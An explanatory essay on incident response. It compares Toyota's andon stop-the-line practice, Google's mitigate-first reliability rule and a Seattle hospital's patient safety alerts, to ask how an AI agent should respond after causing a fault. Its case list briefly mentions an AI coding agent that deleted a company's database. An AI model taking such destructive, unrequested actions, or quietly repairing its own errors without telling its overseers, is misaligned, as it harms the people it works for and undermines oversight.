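# Stopping the Line or Restoring Service First: Two Rules for Responding to Incidents, and Which Suits an AI Agent

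## The two rules and the steps they put in order

Incident response is the work people do between noticing that something has gone wrong and getting back to normal. Two well-known rules for it appear to conflict. The stop-the-line rule comes from Toyota's car plants, where a worker who finds a fault signals it at once, and the work halts if nobody resolves the fault within a set time. The mitigate-first rule comes from site reliability engineering (SRE), a discipline that began at Google and covers running large online services and responding to their outages. Under this rule, responders reduce the harm to users before looking for the cause. The choice between the rules now also matters for AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions with tools, such as running commands or changing files. Agents make mistakes, some of them destructive, and their designers have to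 decide what an agent should do after making one.

Google's *Incident Response*, a chapter of guidance for reliability engineers, describes a small incident that shows how the rules differ. In May 2017, the company was releasing version 1.88 of Google Assistant, the software that answers spoken commands on its Google Home speakers. A bug made the new version fetch voice-recognition files 50 times as often as expected. Once these requests exceeded the quota set on Google's servers, speakers began answering commands with an error message.

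The team mostly mitigated first. On Monday, May 22, a developer noticed the extra traffic and stopped the release, which had reached 25% of users. A colleague wrongly linked the traffic to a bug already on file, the team obtained a higher quota, and the release resumed. By May 31, half of users had the new version and customers were reporting errors. The team raised the quota again and the complaints stopped. The release reached everybody on Saturday, June 3, and half of users' requests failed that weekend. Another quota increase at 3:33 on Sunday afternoon ended the failures, and the team found the real cause shortly afterwards.

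Under the stop-the-line rule, the developer who saw the traffic on May 22 would have called someone with authority over the release, and the release would have stayed at 25% until the team could explain what was happening. That would probably have prevented the bad weekend. If the explanation took ten days, three quarters of users would have waited that long for the new version while their speakers kept working with the old one. The quarter who already had version 1.88 would have gained nothing from the halt and might still have needed the higher quota.

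According to Google's own review, the team should have postponed the rollout after the first quota increase until it knew the root cause. A halt in May would have done little harm, because the old version still worked. By June 4 every speaker had the faulty version, and there was no rollout left to stop, so it made sense to raise the quota first and study the bug later.

### Five steps

Both rules arrange the same five steps.

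| Step | What it means | In the Google Home incident |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Telling someone who can help or decide that something is wrong | The developer filed a bug report on May 22; the team never declared an incident |
| Halt | Ceasing the work or process so that the fault cannot spread | The developer stopped the release; the team restarted it |
| Mitigate | Reducing the impact of the fault, whether or not anyone knows its cause | The team raised the quota three times |
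| Find the root cause | Identifying the underlying fault that people must remove to keep the incident from recurring | The team settled on the wrong bug in May and found the right one after the last quota increase |
| Record | Writing down what happened and what should change | Developers kept notes in the bug tracker; Google later published a review |

Mitigating an incident and finding its root cause are different steps, though everyday speech calls both "fixing it". *Dear researchers* (Hochstein, 2026), a working reliability engineer's appeal for more research on incidents, describes an outage at the social media company Bluesky in April 2026 that shows the difference. A new internal service was opening thousands of network connections at once, and the system ran out of ports, the numbered slots that connections use. The shortage set off a chain of further failures, which hid the original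 one. Before anyone had found the root cause, the engineers changed the software so that each connection picked a local address at random, which gave the system many more ports to use. The Bluesky engineer who wrote up the outage called this fix "insane", but it restored service, and the team removed it after dealing with the root cause. Hochstein argues more generally that responders act on much weaker evidence than they would accept when debugging, because they want a healthy system as soon as possible and the explanation can wait.

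A generic mitigation is an action, prepared before an incident, that helps with many kinds of fault and can be used without a full diagnosis. The usual example is a rollback, which returns software, settings or data to an earlier state known to work. Google calls generic mitigations "blunt instruments" and warns that they may cause disruptions of their own.

Halting and mitigating overlap too. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* states the mitigate-first rule most bluntly, telling engineers in a major outage to ignore the instinct to look for the root cause and to limit the damage first. Yet the same passage allows that if a bug may be corrupting data beyond recovery, freezing the system may be better than letting it run. Such a freeze is both a halt and a mitigation. Reliability engineers treat halting as one option among several and choose it when carrying on would do more damage, whereas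 on Toyota's line a halt follows by default unless someone resolves the problem in time.

Recording mostly comes last under both rules, but it starts during the incident. After restoring service, engineers write a postmortem, which describes the incident, its causes and the changes to be made. They need evidence to write it, so Google asks responders to save logs and keep notes as they work.

### Whether to halt and whether to tell

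Someone responding to an incident has to decide, before repairing anything, whether to halt and whether to tell anyone. People who contrast the two traditions tend to treat these as one choice between stopping and fixing.

Toyota's equipment makes it easy to confuse calling for help with stopping the line, because a worker requests both with one pull of the andon cord, a rope now often replaced by a button. The pull lights a lamp at once, but the line runs on to the end of the current work cycle and stops there only if the problem remains. This is called the fixed-position stop. Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota’s First Andon Cord?* (2026) distinguishes the andon, which is the whole system of signalling and response, from the cord, which is only one way to activate it. In software, an engineer can do either act without the other, such as announcing an incident while every server keeps running,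 or freezing a server without telling anyone.

The two traditions differ over whether to stop when something goes wrong. Toyota counts stopping when an abnormality appears as part of one of the two pillars of its production system. The stop is meant to keep defective products from moving on. But engineers who run an online service have a reason to avoid stopping it, because a stopped service is an outage.

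The two rules largely agree on telling others about a problem. Google's four-step order for an active incident (assess the impact, mitigate, analyse the root cause, then fix it and write a postmortem) has no step for informing anyone, but the same chapter includes early declaration of incidents among its basic principles. The review of the Google Home incident also lists the team's failure to declare one as a mistake. Google's *Managing Incidents* illustrates the danger of not telling others with an invented outage. A well-meaning engineer named Malcolm deploys a change without telling the colleague in charge of the repair, which Google calls freelancing, and the servers crash after restarting with his change.

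The two rules differ, though, on when to speak up. A Toyota worker signals as soon as they notice an abnormality. One Google team declares an incident if the problem needs a second team, if customers can see the outage, or if the problem is still unsolved after an hour of concentrated analysis. An engineer on that team could work alone for most of an hour on a fault that customers cannot see without breaking the guidelines.

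Telling someone about a problem is also different from escalating it, which means passing it to a person with more authority, knowledge or responsibility. An engineer may signal a problem and keep working on the repair, but an engineer who escalates it gives up at least some of the decision about what to do next.

### Faults found and faults caused

So far the responder has been someone who finds a fault, such as an assembly worker who spots a bad part or an engineer who gets paged. Sometimes the responder caused the fault a moment earlier. It is then tempting to attempt self-repair, which means trying to undo one's own mistake without first handing the decision to someone else. An engineer who announces a mistake and goes straight on to fix it is still doing self-repair, though colleagues at least have a chance to object.

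A fault is harder to handle well when the responder caused it, partly because their judgement has just failed. Someone who deletes the wrong file usually believed it was the right one, and that belief will also guide the repair until something corrects it. There is some laboratory evidence that making an error impairs performance more generally. Adkins, Zhang and Lee (2024), in *People are more error-prone after committing an error*, asked volunteers to press whichever of four keys matched a symbol, and fixed the moment of response so that nobody could gain accuracy by slowing down. Across four experiments, people were less accurate just after an error, even with ample time to prepare, and they tended to repeat the previous mistake. A two-second break between trials did not remove the effect.

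The effect was modest. In the experiment with no break between trials, people who had prepared the right response produced it an estimated 96% of the time after a correct answer and 91% after an error. In the first experiment, which had a one-second break, the drop was about two percentage points. The task was also only pressing keys, so the result does not show how well an engineer repairs a database with ten minutes to think and a colleague on the phone. The concern that a false belief may carry over into the repair does not depend on this result.

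People also have personal reasons not to report their own mistakes. *The Honesty Penalty* (Sloof, Tait and van de Ven, 2026) measured how often workers hid mistakes when real money was at stake. Workers in teams of two did small tasks and knew privately whether they had made a mistake. Their manager then chose between an ambitious project, which would fail if either worker had erred, and a safe one. Disclosing a mistake let the manager choose correctly and raised the project's payoff for everybody, but the manager could also dock a worker's pay. Workers hid their mistakes in 34% of cases in one experiment and 43% in the other. In the first experiment, managers punished workers who disclosed a mistake more than workers who hid one. The punishments were too small to explain the concealment on their own, and the researchers suspect that workers were also protecting their image.

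Some of that burden falls on people who merely find a fault. In Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), manufacturing writer Mark Graban describes what happens when a worker pulls the rope: a lamp with the station number immediately lights up, and a supervisor walks over. If the worker lets the defect pass, the consequences appear later, somewhere else, and aren't attributed to anyone.

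Gold, Gronewold and Salterio (2010), in *The Impact of Error-Management Climate, Error Type and Error Originator*, gave 198 German auditors a hypothetical case in which they discovered an error in finished working papers, and asked how likely they were to report it on a scale from 0 to 10. In an office where people attach blame to mistakes, the auditors rated themselves likelier to report their own error (8.80) than a colleague's (7.86). In an office that tolerated mistakes, there was no significant difference. If these answers are a guide to behaviour, informing on a colleague can be harder than confessing. But the auditors only stated their intentions, and people commonly overestimate how honest they will be, whereas Sloof and his colleagues observed actual concealment. The case also didn't cover faults that nobody caused, such as a worn machine part, which can be reported without accusing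 anyone. Confessing an error seems to be hard in many workplaces, but it may not always be harder than reporting a fault one has found.

### The question and the seven cases

An AI agent that has just deleted the wrong data is in the position of the person who caused the fault. It could stop, tell someone and wait, or it could try to restore the data. Which of these it should do, and in what order, depends on which conditions each rule requires and how many of them hold for an agent.

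The evidence comes from seven cases. Workers on Toyota's assembly line and staff at a hospital that adopted the line stop halt first, while Google's reliability engineers restore service first. At Knight Capital, a stock-trading firm, an attempted repair during 45 minutes of faulty trading made things worse. In two cases, the responder had caused the damage. An engineer at GitLab, which hosts software code, accidentally deleted the company's database, and an AI coding agent deleted the database of a company called PocketOS. The seventh case is AI agents whose job is to respond to outages.

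The cases differ in what is lost by halting, who caused the fault, and whether the responder is a person or a machine. This variety helps show what each rule depends on. Seven cases are far too few to show how often either rule succeeds, and famous incidents are more likely than most to have gone badly.

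## Toyota's assembly line and the andon cord

The andon cord is an application of jidoka, Toyota's principle of stopping work when a machine or a worker detects something abnormal. The principle is older than the company's cars. According to Lean Blog, Sakichi Toyoda, the founder of the Toyota group, developed a power loom in 1896 that stopped itself when a thread broke. Somebody had to watch an ordinary loom because it would keep weaving faulty cloth, but one person could look after several of Toyoda's looms.

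A car assembly line costs more to stop. Hundreds of people may work along it, and when the conveyor halts for one of them, it also halts for others who have no problem. Toyota therefore delays the stop briefly after a worker requests it, and uses that time to send help.

### From the pull to the restart

If a worker cannot get a seatbelt bolt to tighten, they pull the cord, which sounds an alarm and turns on a yellow light for that station. The team leader, who looks after a handful of stations, comes running. According to Jeff Liker and David Meier's handbook *The Toyota Way Fieldbook*, as summarised in Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory*, the leader has perhaps 5 to 30 seconds before the line is due to stop, depending on when the worker pulled the cord. On a line with a 100-second work cycle, a pull 80 seconds into the cycle leaves 20 seconds.

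If the two of them fix the bolt in time, the leader pulls the cord again. The second pull cancels the request, the light goes back to green and the line never stops. Most problems end this way. Workers can also pull the cord when they have no defect to report. Miller's *Fixed Position Stop System* describes a leader helping someone who has fallen behind to catch up.

If the bolt is still loose at the end of the cycle, the light turns red and the line stops at the fixed position, whether or not the leader has arrived.

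A stop halts only part of the factory. The line is divided into segments that join at U-shaped turns, with a small store of cars, called a buffer, at each turn. When one segment stops, the next keeps working on the cars in the buffer. According to Liker and Meier, the buffers hold no more than about ten minutes of work in total, so a long stop still spreads to other segments.

In *Use of a Queueing Model to Design a Lean System*, an MIT teaching case based on Chrysler-sponsored research, Flinchbaugh shows how an engineer might choose the sizes. His example has 33 workstations per segment, which he considered close to Toyota's practice, and room for 15 cars in each buffer. At 103 seconds a car, a full buffer would last about 26 minutes, well over Liker and Meier's figure. The last segment would still run out of cars 8% of the time. Larger buffers would reduce that loss, but they take up space,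 cost money, and delay the discovery of defects because cars wait longer between segments.

Restarting a segment also takes time. Liker and Meier compare it to traffic at a green light, where cars set off one after another. Toyota sounds a signal at the restart so that workers can get back in step. The time lost to a stop is therefore somewhat longer than the time the conveyor stands still, which is another reason to solve a problem before the end of the cycle.

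Toyota's own descriptions help explain why many people believe that pulling the cord stops the line at once. According to Toyota UK's online guide *Andon*, activating the alert "automatically halts production". A reader pointed out that Toyota's Kentucky plant had described the cord as an alert that stops the line only if the team leader cannot solve the problem in time. Toyota UK replied that both descriptions were essentially correct. On its virtual factory tour, Toyota likewise tells visitors that work will not resume until someone has resolved the problem, without mentioning that work may not have stopped. Saying that a pull stops the line correctly conveys that any worker can trigger a stop, but it omits the delay after the pull, during which most stops are avoided.

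### Why the line finishes the cycle first

An instant stop would interrupt everyone in the segment mid-task. With 33 stations, 32 people who had no problem would have to stop and later remember where they were. Miller gives the example of a worker who has only partly tightened a set of bolts when the line stops. If the worker forgets the rest after the restart, a stop meant to contain one defect has caused another. If the line instead stops at the end of a cycle, everyone has finished a job and can start the next one after the restart. In its 1992 booklet on the production system, quoted by Lean Blog, Toyota says that waiting gives the supervisor time to solve the problem and keeps the workstations in step if the line does halt.

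The Lean Enterprise Institute's *Fixed-Position Stop System* also describes two problems that the arrangement was meant to solve. Workers were reluctant to pull a cord that would stop the whole line immediately, and an immediate stop wasted production on small faults that a leader could fix within the cycle. Because the stop is delayed, a mistaken pull does little harm. If the worker was wrong about the seatbelt bolt, the team leader has only walked a few metres unnecessarily.

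Safety hazards are an exception. Miller states that the line should stop immediately for them, wherever the car is. A loose seatbelt bolt can wait 30 seconds because it can't hurt anyone while the car is in the factory, but a worker whose sleeve has caught in the conveyor could be injured in that time. The fixed-position stop suits faults that do no further harm before the end of the cycle.

Ford hung a stop cord over its workers before Toyota did. According to Lean Blog, a 1931 book about Ford's River Rouge complex in Michigan describes a cord that managers expected workers to use. Pulling it stopped the conveyor at once and lit a lamp in a control room, and a mechanic set out if the stoppage lasted more than two minutes. Toyota instead sends help first and stops the line only if the help fails. Toyota executives toured River Rouge in 1950 and may have picked up the idea there, though no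 one has shown that they did.

### What the cord depends on

Liker and Meier warn factories not to introduce line stops until they have a stable process and people who can respond. On an unstable process, workers call for help faster than team leaders can answer. The stops multiply, and workers learn that pulling the cord only creates trouble.

Toyota's own lines may not have been so stable at the start. Shin and Min (2008), in *Assuring quality at the source with varying worker skills*, recount that when Taiichi Ohno, the engineer who shaped the production system, first let workers stop the assembly lines, the lines stopped often and the workers became discouraged. Errors then fell sharply as workers learned to trace problems to their causes. If so, frequent stopping helped make the process stable, but only after a bad period. Liker and Meier's advice would still be sound for a factory whose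 managers would abandon the cord during that period.

Keeping team leaders free to respond is expensive. In Flinchbaugh's description, each leader supports a team of six to ten, and a segment has three or four leaders. Most of the time no light is flashing, and a manager looking for savings will notice several people who are not building cars. Takehiko Harada, who wrote a book on Ohno's management, warned against giving leaders production work during this time, because a leader who is busy at one station arrives late at another. Ohno told leaders to go as soon as the light flashed. When no one was calling, Harada wrote, they should look into the causes of earlier calls.

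Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026) quotes a 2019 review by a logistics employee at the truck maker Hino, then a Toyota subsidiary, that describes what Harada feared. According to the reviewer, the West Virginia plant was short of staff, and team leaders usually covered a workstation themselves, so they were not available to lead or step in. This is one anonymous complaint and does not establish how common the problem was at Hino or elsewhere, but it does show that a company's connection to Toyota does not guarantee that team leaders will be free to help.

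Workers also need to know what normal work looks like, or they cannot tell when to pull the cord. On an assembly line, each job has a set sequence, a set time and a clear standard, such as whether a bolt is tight. Toyota discovered how much it relied on this when it tried to extend jidoka to its offices in 2007. Manabe, Heller and Marinov (2026), in *Applying the Jidoka concept to white-collar departments*, report that the shop-floor practices could not be carried over directly, mainly because office staff handle information, not objects. Toyota therefore broke office work down into single decisions. For each one, staff specify the information they need before starting and the criteria the result must meet before they pass it on.

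### Georgetown and Dearborn

According to *The triumph of lean production*, a BBC report (Schifferes, 2007), workers pulled the cord 2,000 times a week at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, and twice a week at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan.

Most pulls do not stop the line, which makes the Georgetown figure easier to understand. If each of 2,000 pulls had halted a single line for one minute, it would have lost 33 hours of production a week. The Dearborn figure is harder to explain. Schifferes does not give the number of workers at either plant or describe how anyone counted the pulls, and the plants made different vehicles. But such differences could hardly account for a factor of a thousand, and it is even less likely that a new Ford plant had a thousandth as many faults.

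Schifferes blamed generations of mistrust between workers and managers at Ford. Liker later gave a fuller account in an updated version of Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007). He said Ford had prepared carefully. It worked with former Toyota employees for a couple of years before the plant opened, and it created team leaders who had no station of their own and could respond when a worker pulled the cord. According to Liker, Ford's finance department then compared Dearborn with Kentucky Truck, a sister plant that built the same trucks without team leaders. Dearborn would lose its team leaders unless it showed better output and quality.

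Liker thinks the old culture prevailed, including a seniority system that let long-serving workers claim other people's jobs. He agrees with Schifferes about the mistrust but considers it only part of the explanation. He believes the Dearborn approach would have worked with more time and better conditions, though he admits he cannot prove it. His account is secondhand and came years afterwards, but the threat from the finance department is plausible because team leaders' wages are easier to find in the accounts than the savings from the defects they prevent.

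It is unclear whether Ford improved later. For Lean Blog's *Did Ford's Andon Cord Problem Ever Get Fixed?* (2026), Mark Graban asked former Ford managers and specialists in Toyota's methods about this. Most said the company became more open about problems under Alan Mulally, its chief executive from 2006 to 2014, and then slipped back. Graban cautions that nearly all the former Ford specialists he reached had left between 2003 and 2008, so they were describing most of Mulally's tenure from outside the company.

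A few months later, Graban read about sixty anonymous reviews by workers at three Ford sites, most of them from the previous two years. Several described pressure to keep the line running, as did a 2020 review from a BMW plant in South Carolina. Such reviewers are not a fair sample of a workforce, and Graban does not treat them as one. At most, the reviews suggest that some workers still expect to get in trouble for stopping production, and that this may not be limited to Ford.

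A worker who expects trouble for pulling the cord has good reason to leave it alone, since a pull is public and a missed defect is seldom traced back. Graban argues on Lean Blog that the leader's behaviour in the first few seconds after a pull has the most influence on whether workers will pull again, especially when a worker has been wrong twice in a row. A leader who arrives promptly and without irritation makes the next pull easier. Graban also thinks that many workers stay silent because they have reported problems before and nothing happened, and a leader's politeness alone would not fix that.

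A plant that keeps its line running despite defects may still have to stop later to fix them. In July 2024, Carlos Tavares, then chief executive of Stellantis, told analysts that too many of the carmaker's American-built vehicles needed repairs after assembly. He singled out the Sterling Heights plant, which builds Ram trucks, and said that when the repair backlog grows large enough, the company has to halt the main plant to clear it.

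### When a stop pays for itself

Li and Blumenfeld built mathematical models at General Motors to work out when stopping a line produces more good cars than carrying on and repairing the defects later. In *Analysis of Andon Type Transfer Production Lines* (2005), they found that stopping produces more good units when repairs are short. A short repair loses little production, and the units that follow it need no rework. They returned to the subject in *Quantitative analysis of a transfer production line with Andon* (2006).

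Whether stopping helps also depends on the kind of fault. Kim's MIT doctoral thesis, *Integrated Quality and Quantity Modelling of a Production Line* (2005), distinguishes persistent failures from independent defects. After a persistent failure, such as the broken thread in Toyoda's loom, every item is bad until somebody repairs the machine, so it should stop as soon as possible. An independent defect happens by chance, and the next item is no more likely than usual to be bad, so stopping the machine loses working time without preventing further defects.

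One bad part is often not enough to tell which kind of fault produced it. Kim therefore modeled two machines with a buffer between them and compared stopping after one defect with stopping only after two in a row. Each machine could slip from a good state, in which it made occasional defects by chance, into a bad state, in which every part was defective. With Kim's basic settings, stopping after one defect produced more good parts only if a machine in its good state made at least about 99.7% of its parts correctly.

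The threshold is so high because false alarms waste production. A needless stop loses about five parts if a repair takes five cycles, which is roughly the figure Kim assumes for car factories. At 99.7%, chance alone produces a bad part about once in 333, but two in a row only about once in 111,000. Waiting for the second defect therefore avoids nearly all false alarms, and it adds one bad part each time the machine really fails. Stopping after one defect becomes more attractive when repairs are quicker or the machine fails more often.

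Toyota requires more than 99.99% of parts to be good, and Kim concludes that stopping after one defect is probably close to the best policy in its plants. This conclusion depends on inspection being free of errors. If inspectors sometimes reject good parts, a single reported defect is weaker evidence of a problem with the machine.

In Kim's model, the machine stops as soon as the policy requires it. On Toyota's assembly line, the team leader looks at the problem before any halt, and may be able to tell whether a loose bolt is one worker's mistake or the first of a bad batch. The worker can therefore pull the cord on weaker evidence than would justify stopping the line.

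Shin and Min (1995), in *An analysis of line‐stop strategy in just‐in‐time manufacturing*, modelled a line with randomly varying task times and found that stopping it to fix defects had a lower expected cost than sending them to a separate repair station. In their 2008 paper, they generated 3,200 test problems for lines of 10 to 100 stations. They gave each worker a probability between 80% and 100% of doing a task correctly, and probabilities in the same range of spotting a defect and of repairing it. Stopping reduced the cost of defects by 84% to 99% on lines of 10 stations and by 40% to 83% on lines of 100. The savings depended on how they arranged the workers by skill.

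These savings are weak evidence for stopping the line, because the 2008 model ignores the production lost during a stop and treats a successful repair at the workstation as free. It also assumes that almost no faulty units reach customers from a line that stops, since its formula lets a bad unit through only if every worker on the line makes a mistake and every worker misses it. Most of the savings follow from these assumptions. If every probability is 90%, ten workers who leave repairs for later produce 65% faulty units, while ten who stop and repair scrap about 9%. That is a saving of 87%, not counting the cost of the stops.

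The decline on longer lines is more informative. Shin and Min cite a 1990 study by Robinson, McClain and Thomas that also found stopping worked better on shorter lines. Toyota's buffers turn one long line into several short ones. Shin and Min also cite a study of automatic assembly systems that found no significant difference in productivity between the two policies unless defects were common.

An invented example shows how the costs fit together. Suppose that one pull in ten ends in a stop, that a stop lasts two minutes, and that each minute costs $1,000 in lost production. A pull then costs $200 on average. If a defect costs $50 to rework after the car has moved on, pulling pays once the fault would repeat on more than four cars. The answer changes sharply if the team leader solves fewer problems in time:

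| Pulls that end in a two-minute stop | Average cost of a pull | Number of faulty cars above which pulling pays |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten | $200 | 4 |
| One in two | $1,000 | 20 |
| Every pull | $2,000 | 40 |

The last row describes a cord that stops the line every time. With the same faults and the same rework cost, a worker would need to expect ten times as many faulty cars before pulling made sense. The example leaves out the team leaders' wages, which the factory pays whether or not anyone pulls. It may also understate the cost of rework. Shin and Min mention a rule of thumb that repairs off the line cost ten times as much as repairs on it. If reworking the defect cost $500 instead of $50, a $200 pull would pay for itself on the first car.

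A worker who finds a fault rarely knows how many cars it will affect. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that one fault in twenty comes from a bad batch of parts and would affect 100 cars, while the other nineteen would affect one car each. The average fault would then affect about six cars and cost roughly $300 in rework, at $50 a car. It is therefore worth spending $200 to pull the cord every time, even though the pull will cost more than it saves in nineteen of the twenty cases.

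## A hospital that adopted the line stop

In 2002, executives from Virginia Mason Medical Center, a 336-bed hospital in Seattle, spent two weeks in Japan studying how factories prevent defects. Cathie Furman, the nurse in charge of quality, watched a Toyota worker stop the line and saw colleagues come to help. She thought people in a hospital would have screamed at a nurse who did that. In a staff survey that year, most employees said they believed that reporting their own mistakes would get them punished or fired. The incident reports they did file often sat on a shelf for months.

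That autumn the hospital introduced the Patient Safety Alert, its version of Toyota's cord. Any employee who sees something that has harmed a patient, or could, must report it at once and stop any activity that might do further harm. According to Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade*, a chapter from a 2011 book about the hospital, some people objected that mistakes in medicine were too common for such a rule. Furman recalled the fear that "we would never get the line started again".

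Gary Kaplan, the chief executive, went ahead anyway and asked his senior colleagues to drop whatever they were doing when an alert came in. Toyota sends a team leader, but Kaplan chose executives to show staff that the hospital was serious. Executives could also help a nurse who objected to a doctor's order, because they could overrule the doctor.

### From the call to the halt

*Alert system helps stop error before it harms* (2009) describes how the hospital handled alerts. Staff raised them through a hotline or a website, and one of five patient safety specialists was always available to respond. Each alert received a colour, which set the deadline for resolving it.

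| Colour | What it covers | Deadline | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Serious harm or the threat of it, and some other grave matters such as disruptive behaviour | 24 hours | About 1% |
| Orange | Less severe problems, often involving several departments | 72 hours | About 8% |
| Yellow | Slips and hazards that do not immediately threaten life | One week | About 91% |

For a red alert, the specialist called a senior executive, who went to the scene and decided whether anyone involved should stop working, temporarily or for good.

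The hospital introduced the colours in February 2005. Until then only significant events qualified as alerts, and everything else went into the old incident reports. Doctors argued that some complications were unavoidable, such as an infection after surgery on a dirty wound. Staff spent so long debating what was significant that they were slow to fix the problems. The hospital therefore abolished the incident reports and made every safety concern an alert, including minor ones such as an out-of-date tuna sandwich.

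### What can stop when a patient cannot

A hospital can halt a procedure, withhold a drug or take a member of staff off duty while other people look after the patient. It cannot halt care as a whole, because a bleeding patient gets much worse after ten minutes without treatment, whereas a car with a loose bolt is no worse after ten minutes on a stationary conveyor.

One episode at Virginia Mason involved two such halts. A nurse about to give chemotherapy noticed that the patient had not had two required tests, one of them a heart scan. The doctor told her to begin anyway. She phoned the head of cancer services, who told the doctor the tests had to come first. The doctor rang the nurse and berated her. She reported this too, and the head of cancer services raised an alert that took the doctor off duty during an investigation. In a later account, Virginia Mason Institute's *Protecting Patients,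 Engaging Staff and Saving Costs*, the nurse raised both alerts herself and the procedure was already under way. In both versions, the halt held because someone with authority over the doctor supported the nurse.

Sometimes the safest first step is a repair. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Going Lean in Health Care* (2005) describes a nurse who saw a pink wristband on a patient with operable cancer. Pink meant that staff should not try to resuscitate him. The patient thought it marked his drug allergies, but the correct colour for those was orange. The nurse changed the band and then told her manager, who raised an alert. If she had left the pink band on while she waited for an executive, and his heart had stopped, staff might have let him die. The repair was also quick, easy to check and easy to reverse. By the next morning the hospital was printing "Allergy Alert" on the orange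 bands.

Many medical errors cannot be reversed like that. In 2003 a Virginia Mason doctor prescribed 25 milligrams of a heart drug to a frail patient. The pharmacist misread the handwriting as 75, the patient's heart slowed dangerously, and he died soon afterwards. The prescription also contained an abbreviation that the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, had advised against. The hospital's investigators concluded that the clerk, the pharmacist and the nurse should each have stopped when they saw it. Stopping then would probably have taken only a phone call. Once the patient had taken the drug, doctors could only try to counteract its effects.

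The hospital later added a halt for people whose actions may have caused harm. Kaplan (2023), in *Transforming Healthcare*, describes a "Clinician Autopause" after a death or serious injury closely tied to one person's action. The clinician steps back for a variable period to recover and reflect, while colleagues take over. The pause's stated purpose is to support the clinician. It may also protect the next patient if clinicians, like the people in Adkins and her colleagues' key-pressing experiments, are more error-prone after a mistake.

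### The death of Mary McClinton

The alert system was two years old when Mary McClinton, aged 69, came to Virginia Mason on November 4, 2004, for a procedure on a brain aneurysm. Three steel bowls of clear liquid stood on the preparation table. One held dye for the X-ray images, one saline, and one chlorhexidine, an antiseptic for cleaning skin. The hospital had recently switched to chlorhexidine from a brown antiseptic that was easy to tell from the clear dye. A technician put the antiseptic in a syringe labelled as dye, and the radiologist injected it.

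McClinton woke in terrible pain. The radiologist raised an alert immediately, but nobody knew what was wrong, so her doctors had to treat the damage while they searched for the cause. They worked out that she had received the antiseptic, but she died 19 days after the procedure.

Stopping to label or replace the bowls before the injection could have saved her. Robert Caplan, one of the hospital's physicians, said later that some staff had seen the set-up and wondered whether it was safe, but had kept the thought to themselves. They had the right and the duty to raise an alert, but a set-up that looks a little risky and has not yet hurt anyone is harder to report than a loose bolt.

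A week after the error, the hospital told all its staff what had happened and blamed the system rather than any individual. It also apologised publicly. It began supplying chlorhexidine on swab sticks so that nobody could draw it into a syringe. Its leaders replaced their list of goals for 2005 with one goal, patient safety, and tied executives' pay to it. From 2007 executives had to present every red alert to a committee of the board. The hospital decided to accept alerts about minor concerns three months after McClinton's death, although Furman attributed the decision to the time staff had wasted arguing about whether concerns were significant.

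### What the hospital's figures count

Virginia Mason averaged about 3 alerts a month in 2002, 17 by the end of 2004, and 285 in 2006. In a 2007 journal article, *Applying the Toyota Production System*, Furman and Caplan reported a total of 6,112 alerts by December 2006. Nurses had raised 44% of them, non-clinical support staff 23%, managers 20% and physicians 8%. The 50,000th alert came in September 2014.

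Much of the early growth came from the change in definition. Staff raised at most 17 alerts a month before February 2005, or a few hundred in all, so more than nine in ten of the 6,112 came after minor concerns began to count. If about 1% of alerts were red in 2006, staff raised roughly three red alerts a month, about the same as the monthly total for all alerts in 2002, when only significant events qualified. Serious alerts may still have increased, because the old and new categories do not match exactly. The growth suggests that staff became more willing to report problems, or at least small ones.

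These totals include alerts that didn't halt anything. One employee reported a loose strip of tape on a stair, and someone had fixed it by the next day without any work having to stop. Red alerts don't always involve a halt either, since they include injuries from falls that have already happened. Some yellow alerts probably interrupted a task for a minute or two, but since about 91% of alerts were yellow, most alerts were probably only reports. This helps explain why the hospital kept running. A hospital is also less tightly connected than an assembly line, so withholding one patient's chemotherapy need not delay the patient in the next room.

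The hospital's main evidence that the system worked is a 74% fall in liability claims between May 2005 and May 2015. This suggests that encouraging staff to report mistakes did not bring a flood of lawsuits, as some had feared. But it doesn't show how much the alerts contributed, because during the same decade the hospital also redesigned much of its care and began apologising to injured patients and paying the extra costs of their injuries. The hospital estimated that only one harmed patient in eight sued, so apologies could reduce claims without making patients safer.

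Malpractice costs were also falling across Washington. According to Seattle Weekly, the state's doctors and hospitals paid $270 million in malpractice premiums in 2004 and $200 million in 2009, a fall of about a quarter. Kaplan told the Senate HELP Committee, which oversees health policy, that Virginia Mason's liability insurance had fallen by 56% from 2004 to 2010. The hospital seems to have done better than the state as a whole, but part of its improvement would probably have happened anyway. Chance also affects the figures, because insurers counted only 458 claims in the whole state in 2008 and a single hospital's share would have been small. The 74% figure comes from an institute that teaches Virginia Mason's methods to other hospitals. An independent comparison of patient records from before and after 2002, at Virginia Mason and at similar hospitals, would be much better evidence.

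Outside investigators have found serious lapses at the hospital. Between 2012 and 2014, contaminated scopes spread drug-resistant bacteria among its patients. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *State investigators criticize Virginia Mason response to superbug outbreak*, the hospital linked 39 infections and 18 deaths to the outbreak but did not file a required report with the state. It also decided at first not to tell patients and their families, but later reversed that decision, according to the Associated Press's *Widow sues Seattle hospital over 'superbug' death*. Its staff were raising hundreds of alerts a month during those years, which suggests that reporting problems to one's own managers is easier than reporting them to outsiders.

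In an unannounced inspection in May 2016, the Joint Commission found that the hospital had not met 29 standards. According to *TJC denies accreditation for deficiencies*, one of them concerned the labelling of medications and other solutions, the kind of fault that had killed McClinton. The hospital said most of the failures involved details of the standards, and it regained full accreditation later that year. The inspection suggests that a hospital can collect tens of thousands of alerts and still miss a familiar hazard, though one inspection does not measure how many patients were harmed.

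### Stops that leave no record

Unlike staff at Virginia Mason, who often signalled without halting anything, staff at a public hospital in Romania often halted work without signalling. Nacu, Constantin and Rogozea (2026), in *Ethical, Medicolegal, and Organisational Pressures Shape Patient Safety at Hospital Interfaces*, asked six nurses and six physicians there to each describe a recent incident or near miss. In these accounts, staff repeatedly noticed a mismatch, stopped, corrected it and carried on. An intensive care nurse refused to give heparin, a blood thinner, until colleagues had clarified its concentration. Laboratory staff noticed that a label did not match the register, and the samples were withdrawn before analysis.

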